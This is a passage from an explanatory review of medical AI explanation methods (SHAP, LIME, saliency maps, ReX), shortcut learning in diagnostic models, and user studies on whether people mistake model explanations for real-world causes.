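Once someone has set the glucose value, it carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the carbohydrates get a score of zero. Glucose keeps its positive score, although it is an effect of diabetes. The formula concerns Y itself rather than one model's output, so it is more directly about the disease than the other versions are, but it still measures how informative a feature is. It removes the bias from colliders but leaves the association from the confounder. For the patient with stained fingers, it gives tobacco a score of 2.5 and staining a score of 1, because staining on its own predicts lung damage.

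### Counterfactuals, LIME and saliency maps

Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem of dividing credit because they describe only a change that would alter the output. Suppose the hospital's first model flags patients whose output is above 1. A counterfactual explanation for this patient is that the model would not have flagged them if their staining had been 0.5. This is a true causal claim about the program, but it can't include tobacco because the program has no field for it. Counterfactual explanations also usually ignore the effects that features have on each other, as in the bank example.

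LIME gets its simple formula, usually a weighted sum, by running the model on variations of one input. Each variation is an intervention on the input, but the explanation consists of the formula's weights, and the formula may approximate the model poorly. For images, LIME first uses a separate program to divide the picture into patches of similar pixels. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, point out that LIME doesn't refine these patches. If one patch contains both a tumour and a piece of skull, LIME can't show which one affected the output.

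Many saliency maps come from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the gradient at a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions of the image. Because gradients measure the response to small changes, the map may not show what the model would do if a structure were removed from the image.

Integrated Gradients deals with larger changes by moving gradually from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x. The share of pixel i is

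(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average gradient for that pixel along the way.

If the baseline is black, a black pixel has xᵢ = x′ᵢ and gets no credit, however much it affects the model's output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found this bias against dark pixels in several methods and corrected it by averaging over many real images as baselines. On a chest X-ray, air outside a collapsed lung looks dark, so a black baseline could hide the area that led to the diagnosis.

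### How ReX finds a sufficient region

ReX, the tool that highlighted an eyeball in a brain scan, searches for a part of the image that is enough by itself to produce the model's classification. Chockler and colleagues derive this method from the theory of actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event. That theory differs from the use of causal models to predict a treatment's effect across a population, although Judea Pearl helped develop both.

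Actual causation starts from the familiar test of whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. The test has trouble when several things would each have been enough. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give the example of a forest that one match can burn down, where two arsonists each drop a match. Removing only one match wouldn't save the forest, so their definition treats the two matches together as the actual cause. In other cases, the definition allows some variables to stay fixed at their actual values during the test. It always requires that the cause contain nothing superfluous.

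To apply this to an image, ReX treats every pixel as a switch that is either on, showing its original value, or off, showing a masking value. An explanation is a set of pixels that produces the original classification when all the others are off, and from which no pixel could be dropped. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so ReX approximates:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the model with different combinations of them masked.
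2. It gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that is sufficient alone gets 1, while each part of a smallest sufficient set of five gets 1/5.
3. It divides the responsible rectangles again and repeats the process until the pieces are very small.
4. It starts over with other random divisions and averages the results into a ranking of pixels.
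5. It adds pixels in order of rank to a fully masked image until the model gives the original classification.

In tests on everyday photographs, the resulting regions averaged 3% to 5% of the image, smaller than those from the other tools that work without access to a model's internals. ReX checks each region directly by running the model on that region alone.

The check shows that the region is sufficient, but not that it is the only sufficient one. In one photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the model to recognise the bus, and so was a separate region containing the front tyre and a small piece of the rear one. Similarly, a doctor who saw only a highlighted tumour couldn't rule out that an eyeball would also have been enough. Because other regions may also be sufficient, masking only one may leave the classification unchanged. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations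 in Image Classification* (2025) treats necessary explanations separately and proves that, for some classifiers, sufficient and necessary explanations need not share any pixels.

Negative results are also difficult to explain. If the model classifies a fully masked scan as "no tumour", it needs no pixels to produce that answer, so the explanation is empty. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's fuller definition of explanation can deal with absences.

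Like interventional SHAP, ReX also runs the model on unrealistic inputs. SHAP may combine two patients' values into one patient with both a recent pregnancy and prostate cancer, and ReX uses scans that are mostly blank. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually all of the masked images are unlike the training data, but reports that the regions almost always overlap with the outline a person drew around the object. This is some reassurance that the masking doesn't produce nonsense, but overlap can't be a general test of faithfulness, since the eyeball was a valuable finding because it lay outside the tumour.

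A tumour presses on the tissue around it, so removing it would change other parts of the scan, but ReX leaves the other pixels as they are. Chockler and colleagues defend this by arguing that a classifier works "over data, not over what the image represents". They are right about the classifier, but this also means ReX can't show what removing the tumour would do to the patient.

### What "causal" means in the dispute over SHAP

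CHAI Hub calls ReX causal and says that SHAP and LIME "should not be interpreted causally". Janzing and colleagues derive interventional SHAP from the do-operator and regard a model's inputs as causes of its output. The two sources disagree mostly about what "causal" means. CHAI Hub uses it for explanations that identify features sufficient to make the model give its classification. For Janzing and colleagues, an explanation counts as causal if its values are calculated by setting the model's inputs and computing the output.

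One invented sepsis alarm sounds if blood pressure is low or lactate, a chemical in the blood, is high. Another sounds only if both are true. When a patient with both is compared with someone who has neither, interventional SHAP gives each reading a share of one half for both alarms. These shares are correct averages of what happens when someone changes the inputs, but they don't show whether low pressure alone would have set off the alarm. ReX's definition of an explanation does, because either reading alone counts as an explanation for the first alarm, while only the two together count for the second.

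CHAI Hub is right that a SHAP value doesn't identify a sufficient cause of the output, and Janzing and colleagues are right that interventional SHAP measures causal effects on the output. CHAI Hub's warning is too broad if it means that SHAP never measures causal effects in a model. The warning applies fully to observational SHAP, which can assign a nonzero value to a variable that the model doesn't use.

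In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "causal" in yet another sense when they criticise SHAP for failing to distinguish causality from correlation. They want attributions to account for causal relationships between the features, as Heskes and colleagues do. Ordinary interventional SHAP and ReX ignore these relationships by design.

A tool can therefore be correctly called "causal" without revealing anything about the causes of a disease. For the patient the hospital's first model flagged, a staining value of 1 is enough to put the output above the threshold. An explanation based on sufficiency would correctly name the stained fingers as the cause of the flag, without mentioning the patient's smoking.

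## Whether accurate medical models rely on causes of disease

The hospital's first model in the stained-fingers example predicted lung damage without any data on smoking. Evidence from real medical models mostly suggests that they too can predict a disease well without learning its causes, although a theorem supports the opposite view. This matters because if most models had to learn causes to predict well, a faithful explanation of an accurate model would usually identify causes.

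### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

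Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was correct about the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

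Testing the model wouldn't have exposed the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go straight to intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records learns the 5% and 11% rates. It also predicts well for new patients, because doctors still send those with asthma straight to intensive care. But if a hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 250 of every 1,000 patients with asthma will die, rather than the predicted 50.

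Asthma may even have caused a lower risk of death in those hospitals, because it led doctors to give intensive care, which prevented deaths. But this effect depended on the doctors' response, so it would disappear if the hospital used the model to change that response. The hospital needed to know the risk under do(treat at home), but the records contained little information about that for people with asthma.

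The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and looked safe as a result. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

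Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352, and its AUROC of 0.857 was the highest of the five models they compared. It learned the asthma rule again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Predicted risk was lower for patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Anyone can read the curves directly, so these patterns can't come from an unfaithful explanation tool.

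### Shortcuts in medical images

The asthma rule at least reflected something about how patients fared. Image models can predict accurately from features that have much less to do with the disease.

*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) compared five explanation tools on a neural network that detects brain tumours. The data were 3,929 MRI slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and a radiologist had outlined the tumours. The network was about 91% accurate. Of the five tools, ReX matched the radiologist's outlines best, but it highlighted an eyeball in one scan that the network had classified correctly.

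Blake and colleagues suggest that the network responded to sharp edges, which eyeballs and tumours both have. If so, it had learned a real property of tumours that was too general to identify them, and it might also flag healthy slices that include the eyes. The highlighted region can't confirm this, because it shows which part of the scan the network relied on, not which property of that part mattered. CHAI Hub describes this flaw as common in brain-imaging models, which led developers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. Blake and colleagues did not intend their network for clinical use and think it was probably a poor model despite its high accuracy.

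Larger studies of chest X-rays measured how much shortcuts can contribute to accuracy. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained a neural network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

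| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone because it could gain accuracy by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. The Indiana figure is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

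Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the training data. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was at each while keeping the overall rate the same. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed greatly, it did better on new images from the training hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

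The first models for detecting Covid had a more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined data the way several published models had. They took 408 X-rays of patients with Covid from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without it from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources perfectly predicted who had Covid. A network trained on these images lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models did no better. A network trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also performed worse on the first set of images.

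Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether these letters affected the networks' predictions by swapping them between an image with Covid and one without. The predicted odds of Covid rose or fell depending on which image the letters came from, and the change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, because the two sources of images had positioned patients differently. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of Covid. The explanations were useful here because the researchers treated them as claims about the networks and tested them by editing the input.

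Treatment can create a shortcut too. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. An earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The network therefore performed worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since most patients with drains had already been diagnosed. Interpreting the drain's importance as causal would also reverse cause and effect, implying that the treatment caused the collapse.

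### Whether current models still use shortcuts

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for the same problem in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on the network's layers to detect collapsed lungs. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without.

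This gap is much smaller than the one in the earlier study, but the labels make it hard to interpret. For patients without a collapsed lung, the drain labels came from another program. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that the program had labelled as having none. They also found that the classifiers' confidence changed from layer to layer in a pattern resembling one that other researchers had seen in networks trained on images with artificial marks. They take this as a sign of shortcuts, though it is less direct evidence than swapping letters on an X-ray.

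In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a program that adds one finding, such as a lung mass, to a normal chest X-ray, and then ran the original and edited images through four existing models. In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for all the other findings tested. Cooke and colleagues think the models partly respond to general signs of a sick patient, which would help them on ordinary data because sick patients often have several problems.

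Some of these changes may have been correct, because the editing program often added more than the team requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those cases was right. Image changes too subtle for radiologists to see may also have affected the predictions.

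Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited images. It relied less on unrelated findings, and its AUROC on outside data improved for five of the six findings tested. But each edited image had only one added finding, which introduced a new misleading pattern, so the model tended to underestimate a finding when another was present.

These audits make it likely that some current imaging models still use shortcuts, but they give only a rough idea of how much. They also covered only a handful of chest X-ray models, so they can't show how common the problem is among the products hospitals buy.

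### Signs that work at other hospitals

A model that learned to ignore shortcuts could still rely on effects of a disease rather than its causes, because a sign that the disease produces can indicate it at any hospital.

Suppose a cloudy patch appears on the X-rays of 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it. The patch has an AUROC of 0.85 at every hospital where those percentages hold, however common pneumonia is there. If 30% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a patient with a patch has a 77% chance of having it. If only 1% do, the chance is about 7%. Developers would have to adjust the predicted probabilities for each hospital, but the patch would still help distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. A letter that one hospital prints on all its images would not help do this within any single hospital, because either every image there has the letter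 or none does.

High urea is a similar sign in the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues note that it can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut. It is a useful warning wherever these conditions raise urea, but removing urea from the blood would not stop the bleeding.

Whether a feature works at another hospital and whether acting on it helps are therefore separate matters.

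| Feature | At another hospital | If someone acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on the X-ray | Fails if that hospital uses different letters | Changing it would do nothing for the patient |
| Chest drain | Works, mostly for patients with a diagnosis | Removing it could harm the patient |
| High urea | Works if the same illnesses raise it | Lowering it could leave the illness untreated |
| History of asthma | Works if doctors treat asthma in the same way | Withholding care would cause deaths |

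The asthma rule could pass a test at every hospital that gives these patients intensive care. Testing a model elsewhere can reveal that it depends on local conditions, but a pattern that exists everywhere will pass whether or not it is causal. DeGrave and colleagues point out that shortcuts can also work elsewhere. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, so if Covid were more common in men everywhere, that information could improve the predictions everywhere without any evidence from the lungs.

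A model that relies on lasting signs of a disease may be entirely suitable for diagnosis, which mostly infers a disease from its effects, but still give no guidance on treatment.

### A theorem about adapting to change

Richens and Everitt (2024) give the strongest reason to expect some models to learn causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, so the theorem covers predictive models, whose decisions are their predictions.

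The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others. They can fix it at a value, shift it by a constant amount or reverse it, and the theorem also includes random mixtures of such interventions. The agent's regret, δ, measures how well it adapts:

δ = expected score of the best possible decisions − expected score of the agent's decisions.

If δ is zero after every such intervention, the agent's decisions are enough to recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the score. If δ is small, they give an approximate causal model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal relationships may be missing.

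The invented sepsis ward shows why adapting requires causal knowledge. Suppose a drug lowered every patient's blood pressure. Then 30% of the patients would have sepsis if sepsis lowers blood pressure, but 63% would if low blood pressure causes sepsis. Suppose also that raising an alarm for the ward is worthwhile if more than 40% of the patients have sepsis. The records fit both models, so an agent that knows only the records can't tell whether to raise the alarm.

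An observer can also infer the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose someone lowers the blood pressure of a share p of the patients and sets the rest to normal. If low blood pressure causes sepsis, the proportion with sepsis is 0.63p + 0.17(1 − p), which reaches 40% when p is one half, and a perfect agent would start raising the alarm there. If sepsis causes low blood pressure, changing the pressure leaves the proportion at 30%, so the agent never raises the alarm. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the causal model.

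Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not change the environment, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Their result holds for almost all such tasks, except finely balanced cases. The agent doesn't have to observe every relevant variable, but it must adapt to interventions on all of them, including the unobserved ones. It may know what intervention has occurred, which makes its task easier.

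Their medical example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do this equally well would need similar knowledge.

Validation at a few hospitals is a much weaker test. It covers only the differences that exist between those hospitals, such as their equipment, their patients and how common the disease is. It doesn't involve interventions such as lowering the blood pressure of everyone on a ward to see whether the sepsis model still works. Some of the differences don't count as interventions in the theorem. Richens and Everitt give selection bias as an example, and selection produced the pattern that made older people look safer in the simulated kidney hospital.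 A good AUROC doesn't establish low regret either, since a model can rank patients accurately while its probabilities are badly wrong.

Success at several hospitals could still be evidence that a model has learned something about causes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. For example, a network that works equally well with many kinds of X-ray machine probably doesn't confuse the effects of the machine with those of the disease. That is useful knowledge about how images arise, but it includes little about what causes pneumonia.

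The theorem also gives a reason to doubt that models trained only on hospital records have learned the causes of disease. Richens and Everitt point out that even with one feature and one label, ordinary data generally can't show which causes the other, as in the sepsis ward. A model trained on such data isn't guaranteed to adapt when someone intervenes, however many patients the data include.

Even if accurate medical models had to learn the causes of disease, an explanation of a model's output could be misleading if read as a list of those causes. A model with perfect causal knowledge of sepsis would still use low blood pressure to diagnose it, so a faithful SHAP chart would list low blood pressure as a leading contributor, even though it is an effect of sepsis. The model's causal knowledge would show in how its decisions changed after different interventions, which an explanation of one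 output doesn't examine.

### Comparing explanations with known effects

A more direct approach is to compare a feature's attribution with its known effect on patients. For treatments, randomised trials give the best estimate of that effect. Ordinary risk models often fail this comparison for blood pressure drugs, linking them to higher risk although trials show they lower it. A faithful attribution would reproduce the error.

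For a fair comparison, the model and the trial need similar patients, the same outcome and the same length of follow-up. They also need to measure the same effect, since an interventional SHAP value leaves out any effect a treatment has through the model's other features.

For many features, researchers can't run a trial to find the answer. Nobody can randomly assign people a history of asthma, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to obtain better training data. A trial that sent home half of all pneumonia patients with asthma would be indefensible.

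Sometimes the true effect is obvious without a trial. A letter printed on an X-ray can't give anyone Covid, so the swapping experiment compared the network's response with an effect known to be zero. This kind of test can expose a false cause, but confirming a plausible one requires intervening on the suspected cause itself, as in the antibiotic study.

If a model matches doctors' expectations on one feature, that gives little assurance about the others, as with the Table 2 fallacy. In the readable pneumonia model, predicted risk rises with age and cancer, as expected, but falls with asthma.

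## Why readers take model explanations for causes in the world, and whether warnings help

A causal reading of a medical model's explanation is often wrong, because an accurate model can rely on signs of a disease, treatments or shortcuts. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations lead people to read them this way. Their two experiments concern salaries rather than medicine, but they come close to measuring the confusion directly.

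### Advice about an office plant

In the first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland imagined that a friend, Tom, had asked them how to raise his salary. They considered nine factors. An advanced degree and the sector someone works in plausibly affect pay. Expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from high pay, and an office plant probably has nothing to do with it.

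Tešić and Hahn assigned the participants at random to three groups:

- The control group (30 people) considered the factors without hearing about AI.
- The prediction group (31) learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32) learned the same and also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

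Participants then gave ratings from 0 to 100. One was for whether they would expect employees with the factor to earn more, and another for whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The ratings separate the belief that a factor predicts salary from the belief that changing it would change salary. (A further rating, of confidence in the first answer, showed no consistent pattern across the two experiments.)

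| Groups compared | Expect higher pay | Recommend acting |
|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | Differ (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Prediction and explanation | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Explanation group higher (p < 0.001) |
| Control and explanation | Differ (p = 0.002) | Explanation group higher (p < 0.001) |

Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The explanations made people more willing to recommend a factor but did not clearly change how well they thought it predicted salary. That is odd if the participants were treating the explanation as evidence, because learning that a factor matters to a prediction should first change beliefs about how well it predicts. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change in those beliefs.

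The explanations made no clear difference to recommendations about degrees and sectors (p = 0.12), which people already thought worth acting on. The effect came from the other seven factors and was small. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size (η²) of 0.03, meaning that a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

A recommendation is an imperfect measure of causal belief. Some questions included the assumption that Tom had the time and money, so that participants would not weigh these against the benefits. But someone who ignores time and money might recommend an office plant even if they thought it had only a slight chance of helping. Participants had also just read a sentence linking the plant to a higher salary, so they might have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

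The explanations didn't come from a real model, and each mentioned only one factor. Tešić and Hahn suspect that explanations combining several factors would have less influence. They expect the effect to be at least as strong on topics people know less about, because explanations raised recommendations even for factors that participants thought were only weakly related to pay. In medicine, listing an unfamiliar protein in an explanation would then be riskier than listing blood pressure. But doctors know more about disease than these participants knew about pay, and only experiments with clinicians can show how much that protects them.

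### Why the two claims are easy to confuse

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, attribute this confusion partly to grammar. Tools such as SHAP produce statements of the form "because X = x, therefore Y = y", which is also how people state the causes of ordinary events. In their example, an employment agency's algorithm rates a job seeker as likely to stay unemployed for at least a year, and the explanation lists the person's age, 56 or over. The age entry did cause the rating, but a reader can easily take the explanation to be about how age affects job prospects, because the wording doesn't rule that out.

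Researchers make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists unsupported claims from published papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Whoever wrote that had presumably run the explanation tool themselves and knew that it analyzed a model. The list doesn't include how often such claims appear, so it shows that technical knowledge doesn't always prevent the mistake, but not how common the mistake is.

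Tešić and Hahn's experiment can't isolate the effect of grammar, because the explanation group not only read a causal-sounding sentence but also learned from it that changing a single factor would have been enough to change the prediction. A cleaner test would give another group the same information in neutral wording.

Counterfactual explanations pose a further problem because people use counterfactuals to work out what caused what. Tešić and Hahn describe an earlier experiment about a runner who takes a painkiller for a sprained ankle, becomes tired as a side effect and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if the runner could have taken one without that side effect than if the alternative would have been just as tiring. Reading what an AI system would have predicted if Tom had owned a plant can prompt the same kind of thinking. Tešić and Hahn also cite Warren, Keane and Byrne's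 *Features of Explainability* (2022) as evidence that counterfactual explanations encourage causal interpretations of a system's features.

Developers still have reasons to use counterfactuals. In a study by Warren and colleagues, reported in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), people learned about blood alcohol from a system's explanations and then made predictions for new cases. They were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in the control condition. In *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, a thesis supervised by Byrne, Celar found that people making their own decisions tended to judge counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. They also decided more accurately with counterfactual explanations, but only when the AI system was right.

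The blood alcohol system was a standard formula whose inputs, such as how much a person drank, do affect blood alcohol, so participants who read its explanations causally would not have been misled. The inputs to a hospital model trained on patient records may not affect the outcome it predicts, so a form of explanation that works well for the formula can mislead when used for the hospital model.

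People also expect an explanation to pick out what matters. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can take in the complete history of an event, so people simplify by comparing it with a similar event that turned out differently. A short list of features looks as if it was selected this way.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. A counterfactual explanation listed the smallest changes that would bring one applicant's score up to a target. Seven of the nine assumed that the listed features were the most important ones for the original score, but they need not be. A feature that contributes a great deal to the score may already have its best possible value. Changing it then can't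 raise the score, so the explanation won't include it.

Finally, readers fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model classifies a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. Readers will assume that it detected the cat's whiskers, when it may have mistaken long grass for whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues base this conclusion on an analysis of what several explanation methods omit, not on tests with readers. But their account fits the sepsis alarm well. The explanation lists a low blood pressure reading and a high score, and the clinician infers from their own knowledge that infection lowered the pressure.

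Wan and colleagues looked for effects of such prior beliefs at six job centres of a public employment agency in Europe. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors there saw an algorithm's rating of each job seeker's risk of long-term unemployment. They kept or changed the rating, then scored their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three of the centres also saw the six features, out of 95, that SHAP ranked highest.

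The team inferred from the final assessments which features the counsellors themselves relied on most, and found seven, such as age and past long-term unemployment. They then compared cases where SHAP listed at least four of these features with cases where it listed none. The gap in confidence between the two groups was 0.28 points larger at the centres with explanations than at the others. When the comparison group was instead cases where SHAP listed up to two of the seven, the gap was only 0.03 points larger.

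So an explanation seems to make people surer when it matches what they already think. This doesn't show that they take the listed features for causes, since a counsellor might feel reassured that the algorithm agreed. Chance is also hard to rule out, because Wan and colleagues randomized centres, not counsellors, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. They reply that differences between centres would be unlikely to produce an effect that grows with the overlap.

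If clinicians react the same way, they will be most confident in explanations that list familiar signs, such as low blood pressure in sepsis.

### When more explanation doesn't help

An obvious remedy for a misread explanation is to add the missing information. Xuan and colleagues tested this on a related error, in which people also draw a conclusion that the explanation can't support, but about the model rather than the world.

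The nine people they interviewed had no training in machine learning. Each studied one applicant's score with a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the score for that applicant changes as one feature varies. (A partial dependence plot is the average of such curves.) With each explanation, they had to answer four questions:

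- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a given feature help or hurt?
- Would the score go up or down if that feature increased?
- What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?

None of the explanations could answer all four questions. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they seldom noticed, and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. Four participants thought that a negative SHAP value meant the applicant should increase the feature. But if the score is highest for middling values, a negative SHAP value could equally mean that the feature is already too high. All nine participants used the shape or size of the ICE curves to judge which features mattered most, which the curves do not measure.

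The researchers then showed participants all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer. Many stuck with the explanation they liked best. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves were the right explanation to use. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never mentioned what was wrong with the original inference. One participant read about SHAP values and still thought the features in the counterfactual explanation were the important ones.

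Xuan and colleagues concluded that people need to hear both why their inference fails and what the right answer is. They built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that does both. When a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen, the chatbot first describes the relevant limit and then supplies an explanation that can answer the question.

The online test included 316 people, who each saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group got only the explanation and a brief note about what it communicates. A second group used a version of the chatbot that described the limits but offered no further explanation. The third used the full version. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation",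 and participants recognised this at the following rates.

| | Explanation and note | Limits described | Limits described and another explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used a chatbot did better even on the four questions that had answers, which suggests they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. With SHAP charts, for example, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot. Chatbot users also spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

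No group in the online study received additional explanations without a description of the limits. The finding that additional explanations alone don't reliably work therefore rests on the nine interviews, which can show how a misreading persists but not how often. There is much stronger evidence that adding another explanation to a description of the limits helps.

All ten questions were about the AI system's scores, so they couldn't show whether participants also believed that whatever raised an applicant's score would make that person more likely to repay.

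That belief may be harder to correct by exploring the model. According to Jacovi and colleagues, people improve their understanding of an AI system by forming a picture of how it works, seeing the system do something that contradicts the picture, and revising the picture. Someone who wrongly thinks that raising an input will raise the score can enter a higher value and see that it doesn't. But a doctor in the invented sepsis ward might believe that blood pressure tablets protect against sepsis. Among patients with low blood pressure, the model gives lower scores to those who take the tablets, so its scores will fit the mistaken belief however many of these patients the doctor enters.

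### What a warning changed

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment tested a warning. It repeated the first with 271 people, but half of each of the three groups also read a note. In the control group, the note was a general reminder that correlation doesn't imply causation. In the explanation group, participants read that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors did not necessarily cause higher pay, and that the explanations described those correlations. Participants saw the note on a separate page and again before they answered the questions.

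Without the note, people who read explanations again gave higher recommendations than people who saw only the prediction. The two groups again showed no clear difference in how well they thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.31). The note lowered the explanation group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of the prediction group.

The note did not bring people's recommendations back to where they would have been without the AI system. In an appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint that compares all six groups, people who read both the explanations and the note still gave higher recommendations than either control group (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002). In this larger experiment, merely learning that an AI system used the factors raised recommendations, and the note made no clear difference to that effect (p = 0.39). Some of the increase may be reasonable, even among people who read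 the note, because a factor that helps predict pay is somewhat more likely to affect it than a factor chosen at random.

A more practical weakness is that the warning tells people a correlation may not be causal, but not which correlations are. With the warning, recommendations appeared to fall for almost all of the nine factors. In the simulated kidney hospital, it would have applied equally to insulin, which had no effect on the disease, and to hypertension, which caused it. A doctor who followed the warning might leave the insulin alone, which would be a benefit, but would have no more reason than before to treat the hypertension.

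The participants also finished the study in less than nine minutes on average. A clinician would see the same sentence beside every patient's score for months, and might soon stop reading it.

### Specific statements, diagrams and training

Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that a statement works better if it addresses the specific inference a reader is about to make. Their baseline group also had a general note but still missed most of the unanswerable questions. The comparison with Tešić and Hahn's warning is loose, since one study measured beliefs about a model and the other measured advice about the world.

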